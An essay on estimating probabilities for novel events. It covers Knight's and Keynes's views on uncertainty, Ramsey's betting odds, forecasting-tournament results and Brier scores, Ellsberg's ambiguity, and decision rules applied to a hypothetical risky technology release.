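In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) described three ways of arriving at a probability. A gambler can calculate the chance of rolling a six from the symmetry of the die. An insurer can't do this for a fire, but can count how many similar buildings have burned down. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can use neither method, because too few situations are enough like his. He still makes an estimate and judges how good it is. Knight called the first two kinds of case "risk" and the third "uncertainty".

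He qualified this distinction heavily. He wrote that nothing is absolutely unique, so someone with a loose enough standard of similarity could count how many past factory extensions had succeeded, though he doubted that a manufacturer would rely on the result. He also suggested using the decision-maker's earlier judgments on all sorts of matters as a different reference class. He thought that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to a single isolated decision, because people treat their estimate like any other probability.

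In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) included the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention among his examples of real uncertainty. Of these he wrote, "We simply do not know." He did not count roulette as uncertain, and considered the weather only moderately so. People have to act despite uncertainty, so they assume that the present will continue, that current prices reflect the future correctly, or that the majority knows best. Keynes warned that such conventions can collapse suddenly because they have so little basis.

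In *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay and King (2020) argue that people often can't list the kinds of things that might happen, let alone say how likely each one is. They call uncertainty "resolvable" if someone can remove it by looking something up or can describe it with a known probability distribution, and "radical" otherwise. They focus mainly on the wide range of situations between long odds at roulette and events nobody could imagine.

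King and Kay use COVID-19 as an example, writing that people knew pandemics were likely, but not enough to attach a probability to a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. But a forecaster could have given that event a very small probability. Planners mainly needed to know the chance of a pandemic in the next decade, and earlier pandemics were some evidence for that. An outcome that nobody has thought of is a harder problem. A forecaster can reserve 10 per cent for "something else", but she still wouldn't know how much harm it would do or how to prepare for it.

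### Probabilities as betting prices

Keynes had argued in an earlier treatise that some probabilities have no numerical value. In *Truth and probability*, Ramsey (1931) replied with a way to measure probability as a degree of belief, shown by the bets a person is willing to accept. Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar theory. Neither theory requires past cases. If a forecaster thinks 18p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the eleventh technology has a serious accident on its first use, her probability of an accident is 18 per cent.

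Suppose a bettor would pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if there is an accident, and 60p for one that pays £1 if there isn't. Someone can sell her both for £1.20, and she will get back £1 whatever happens, losing 20p. If her two prices add up to less than £1, someone can buy both tickets from her and make a certain profit. She avoids a certain loss only if the prices add up to exactly £1. Similar arguments give the other rules of probability, and prices that satisfy them all are called coherent.

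A forecaster's probabilities can be coherent without being accurate. It is coherent to give an accident a probability of 0.1 per cent and no accident 99.9 per cent, but it is also coherent to give each 50 per cent. Ramsey distinguished this "lesser logic" of consistency from a larger logic of which beliefs are good to have. For the larger logic, he proposed judging people's habits of belief by how often they lead to the truth. On this view, someone who sees a yellow toadstool should believe that it is unwholesome to a degree equal to the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. That proportion is a base rate, and it doesn't help with the first toadstool of a new colour unless the observer can choose a wider class, such as all toadstools.

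According to Kay's *Radical uncertainty*, the economist Milton Friedman rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty as invalid in 1976. One argument for keeping it is that a forecaster may give a 50 per cent chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to an unfamiliar machine succeeding, although she knows much more about the coin. A Bayesian can reply that the difference appears when she gets new evidence. After seeing one head, she still gives the coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. If she began by treating every success rate for the machine as equally likely, one success raises her probability of another to 67 per cent. Her prior can therefore represent how firmly she holds a probability. Before she has any relevant cases, however, that probability comes entirely from the prior.

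### Scoring forecasts of one-off events

Forecasting tournaments offer a large-scale way to try Knight's suggestion of using a person's earlier judgments as a reference class. IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran such tournaments from 2011 to 2015, with five university teams competing. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the winning team collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events, such as the 2012 Russian presidential election. The team assigned some volunteers at random to work in groups or to receive training in probabilistic reasoning, and both improved accuracy.

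The organisers used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts made by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. The average score was 0.153. Untrained people working alone scored 0.189, trained groups 0.136 and superforecasters (the best 2 per cent in each year) 0.093.

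Always saying 50 per cent is easy to beat. If only one question in five had turned out yes, someone who said 20 per cent every time would have scored 0.16, almost as good as the average volunteer. Superforecasters would still have done much better. Mellers and colleagues report that they also stayed accurate in later years, which would be unlikely if they had just been lucky. The team's combined forecasts favoured the correct outcome 86 per cent of the time.

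### How much precision the forecasts deserve

If the exact percentages contained no information, rounding them would do little harm. Friedman and colleagues tested this by dividing the scale from 0 to 100 per cent into equal categories and replacing each forecast with the midpoint of its category. They chose the numbers of categories to match the language of intelligence reports. The table shows the median increase in the Brier score across questions.

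| Number of categories | Matching language | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "we judge" or "we believe" | 22% | 142% |
| 3 | low, moderate or high confidence | 7% | 55% |
| 7 | phrases from "remote" to "almost certain" | 1% | 10% |

Rounding clearly removed information from the superforecasters' forecasts, although the relative increases in their errors are large partly because the original errors were small. By Friedman and colleagues' measure, the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability.

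Replacing numbers with words can also mislead people. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30 per cent. They told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean that the odds were favourable.

The results for very small and very large probabilities were less clear. When Friedman and colleagues rounded all volunteers' forecasts below about 14 per cent to 7 per cent, and those above 86 per cent to 93 per cent, accuracy fell on average but improved slightly on the median question. Superforecasters' accuracy fell on both measures.

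Forecasts of catastrophes are often far below 14 per cent, where large relative errors have very little effect on the score. If an event has a 0.1 per cent chance, a forecaster who says 1 per cent makes her expected Brier score worse by only 0.00008. It also takes many outcomes to reveal the error. If 100 independent events each have a 1 per cent chance, there is a 37 per cent chance that none will happen. The tournaments therefore provide good evidence that a superforecaster's 30 per cent means something different from her 40 per cent, but very little about whether her 0.1 per cent means something different from her 1 per cent.

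### New in detail but ordinary in kind

Friedman and colleagues present their results as a challenge to Keynes. They found that precision was useful at every horizon they could test, but acknowledge that none was several years long. Volunteers made the average forecast only 76 days before the question closed, while Keynes was thinking partly of prices twenty years ahead.

Forecasts tend to be less accurate over longer periods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting political forecasts from experts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner report that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. The decline depends on the subject. When Tetlock and other colleagues later checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead, specialists had done better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons,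 but not at predicting border changes.

Distance in time is also different from novelty. The Russian election of 2012 was a one-off event, but there had been many elections with a strong favourite. Another question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date, and it had already tested two. The volunteers were even trained to consider several reference classes before looking at the details of a case. Their success is strong evidence that some people can give useful probabilities to events that happen only once. Knight's manufacturer might have learned more than he expected from other people's factory extensions. But the tournaments provide much weaker evidence about events outside every available reference class.

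IARPA's questions also couldn't test Kay and King's claim about outcomes that nobody can list. The questions had to be precise enough for judges to record the answer, so someone had to describe each outcome in advance.

Superforecasters did well on a wide range of topics, which suggests that some of their skill would carry over to unfamiliar ones. But relying on this means treating all their forecasts as one reference class, and a truly novel question may lack whatever made the others answerable. They gave a low probability to an AI winning a gold medal in mathematics, which then happened. That is a reason for caution, although one miss is not enough to judge a forecaster.

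### Predicting an event and predicting its size

Nassim Taleb, who co-wrote the study of war deaths, has a different objection to drawing conclusions about catastrophes from tournaments. In 2013 he and Tetlock wrote a paper on the difference between forecasting whether something will happen and forecasting how much harm it will do. A forecaster can be right about the probability of crossing a threshold and badly wrong about how much harm crossing it would do.

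Suppose a forecaster correctly says that a factory has a 2 per cent chance each year of an accident that kills more than ten people. If every such accident kills 20, the expected number of deaths is 0.4 a year. If one in a hundred kills 100,000 and the rest kill 20, the expected number is about 20 a year. The yes-or-no forecast gets the same score in both cases, although the expected number of deaths is about 50 times higher in the second.

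Taleb and other co-authors later criticised more sharply the use of tournaments to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers replied in 2022 that the tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' judgments, which required questions that could be settled quickly, and were never meant to assess extreme risks. They admitted it was unclear how much their methods could improve estimates of rare disasters, but asked how Taleb could justify extreme precautions without at least an implicit judgment of how likely the disasters were.

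That question is hard to avoid because choosing between precautions means comparing risks. A town that spends its budget on flood defences instead of an asteroid shelter has treated floods as the more pressing risk, even if nobody wrote down a percentage. But a rough comparison is enough for this choice, and the town doesn't need to know whether the chance of an asteroid strike is one in a million or one in ten million.

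### Ranges instead of single numbers

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which sensible people seem not to use a single probability. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player can bet on red or on black, and wins £100 if that color is drawn. Many people choose red. When they are then offered the same prize for "red or yellow" or for "black or yellow", many of the same people choose "black or yellow".

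No single probability for black fits both choices. People who prefer red to black must think that black has a probability below one third. If they also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", they must think that black is more likely than red, and so above one third, because yellow is in both bets. They avoid what Ellsberg called ambiguity by choosing the bets whose chances they know, which are one third for red and two thirds for "black or yellow".

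A strict follower of Ramsey would call this a mistake. Another response is to let people hold a set of probabilities, so that black could have any probability from zero to two thirds. If the player judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning, the usual choice of red over black makes sense, because red has one third and black has zero. The usual choice of "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" also makes sense, because the first has two thirds and the second has one third.

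The betting argument does not rule out a range either. A forecaster whose range is 1 to 50 per cent can refuse to pay more than 1p for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens, and refuse to sell one for less than 50p. Nobody can trap her into a certain loss. The argument for a single number assumes she must be willing to buy and sell at the same price.

A forecaster who gives a range of probabilities for a novel event has to decide where the range begins and ends. If she allows every possible prior, the range starts at 0 to 100 per cent and no finite record will narrow it, because some of those priors are so firm that the record barely changes them. To get a narrower range, she needs a reason to exclude some priors, just as she would need a reason to choose one prior if she gave a single probability.

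### Choosing with a range of 1 to 50 per cent

Suppose a company is about to release a new machine, and its forecaster thinks the chance of a disastrous fault is somewhere between 1 and 50 per cent. The disaster would cost £500 million. A test that costs £1 million would certainly reveal the fault in time to fix it. The test prevents an expected loss of £5 million if the chance is 1 per cent and £250 million if it is 50 per cent. It is worth its price at any probability above 0.2 per cent, so the company should buy it, and a more precise forecast would not change the decision.

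Suppose that no such test exists, and the company has to release the machine or cancel it. Releasing it earns £100 million, less £500 million if the disaster happens. The expected result in millions of pounds is 100 − 500p, where p is the probability of disaster, so releasing is better if p is below 20 per cent and cancelling is better if p is above it. The range includes values on both sides of 20 per cent. The table also has a third option, a release in stages, which costs £20 million more and prevents 95 per cent of disasters.

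| Expected result (£ million) | If the chance is 1% | If the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | +95 | −150 |
| Cancel | 0 | 0 |
| Release in stages | +80 | +68 |

If the staged release isn't available, the company needs a rule for choosing between the other two options. Using the middle of the range, 25.5 per cent, favours cancelling, while using the geometric mean, about 7 per cent, favours release. Maximin, which chooses the option with the best worst result, favours cancelling, because the worst expected result is zero if the company cancels and a loss of £150 million if it releases.

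Minimax regret favours the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best one available. Cancelling could forgo £95 million and releasing could lose £150 million, so this rule also favours cancelling. If the top of the range were 30 per cent, releasing could lose only £50 million. Minimax regret would then favour release, while maximin would still favour cancelling. These rules don't require choosing one probability from the range, but their results can depend heavily on where the range ends.

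Across the whole range, the staged release is better than cancelling and never much worse than an immediate release. Robust decision making, a method developed by Robert Lempert and others at the RAND Corporation, is a systematic search for options like this. Analysts use a computer model to test a plan under thousands of combinations of assumptions. They identify the combinations in which the plan fails, then revise it to cope with them.

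For a novel case, the search may just replace one unknown with another, because the company has to know how well its precautions work on a machine that nobody has used. If the chance of disaster is 50 per cent and the stages prevent only half of disasters instead of 95 per cent, the staged release loses an expected £45 million. The analysts' model also includes only the kinds of failure they thought of, so Kay and King's objection still applies.

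### What to write down for the eleventh technology

Knight would let the forecaster write an accident rate of, say, 18 per cent if she called it an estimate and separately judged how far to trust it. She could support that judgment with her record on earlier estimates. Keynes would probably have her say she doesn't know and admit that any figure she acts on is a convention. Kay and King would want an account of what might go wrong and why, and a plan that could still work if that account were wrong.

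A follower of Ramsey would ask a forecaster for betting odds on different accident rates. She might give a 10 per cent chance that the rate is below 9 per cent, 50 per cent that it is below 18 per cent and 90 per cent that it is below 55 per cent. The organisers of a forecasting tournament would also ask her to define a serious accident, set a date for checking the answer and revise her odds as news came in. Mellers and colleagues found that how often people updated their forecasts was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy.

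Someone who prefers sets of probabilities would have the forecaster give several forecasts and the assumption behind each. The rate is 9.9 per cent if the eleventh technology behaves like the nearest past case, 18 per cent if the straight line continues, and 55 per cent if the growth is exponential. This is more useful to an insurer than "18 per cent" alone. If the premium covers a rate of 60 per cent, he can sell the policy without deciding which assumption is right. If it covers only 15 per cent, he can see that he would lose money on average if the straight line continued, and can ask an engineer whether there is any reason for accident rates to level off.
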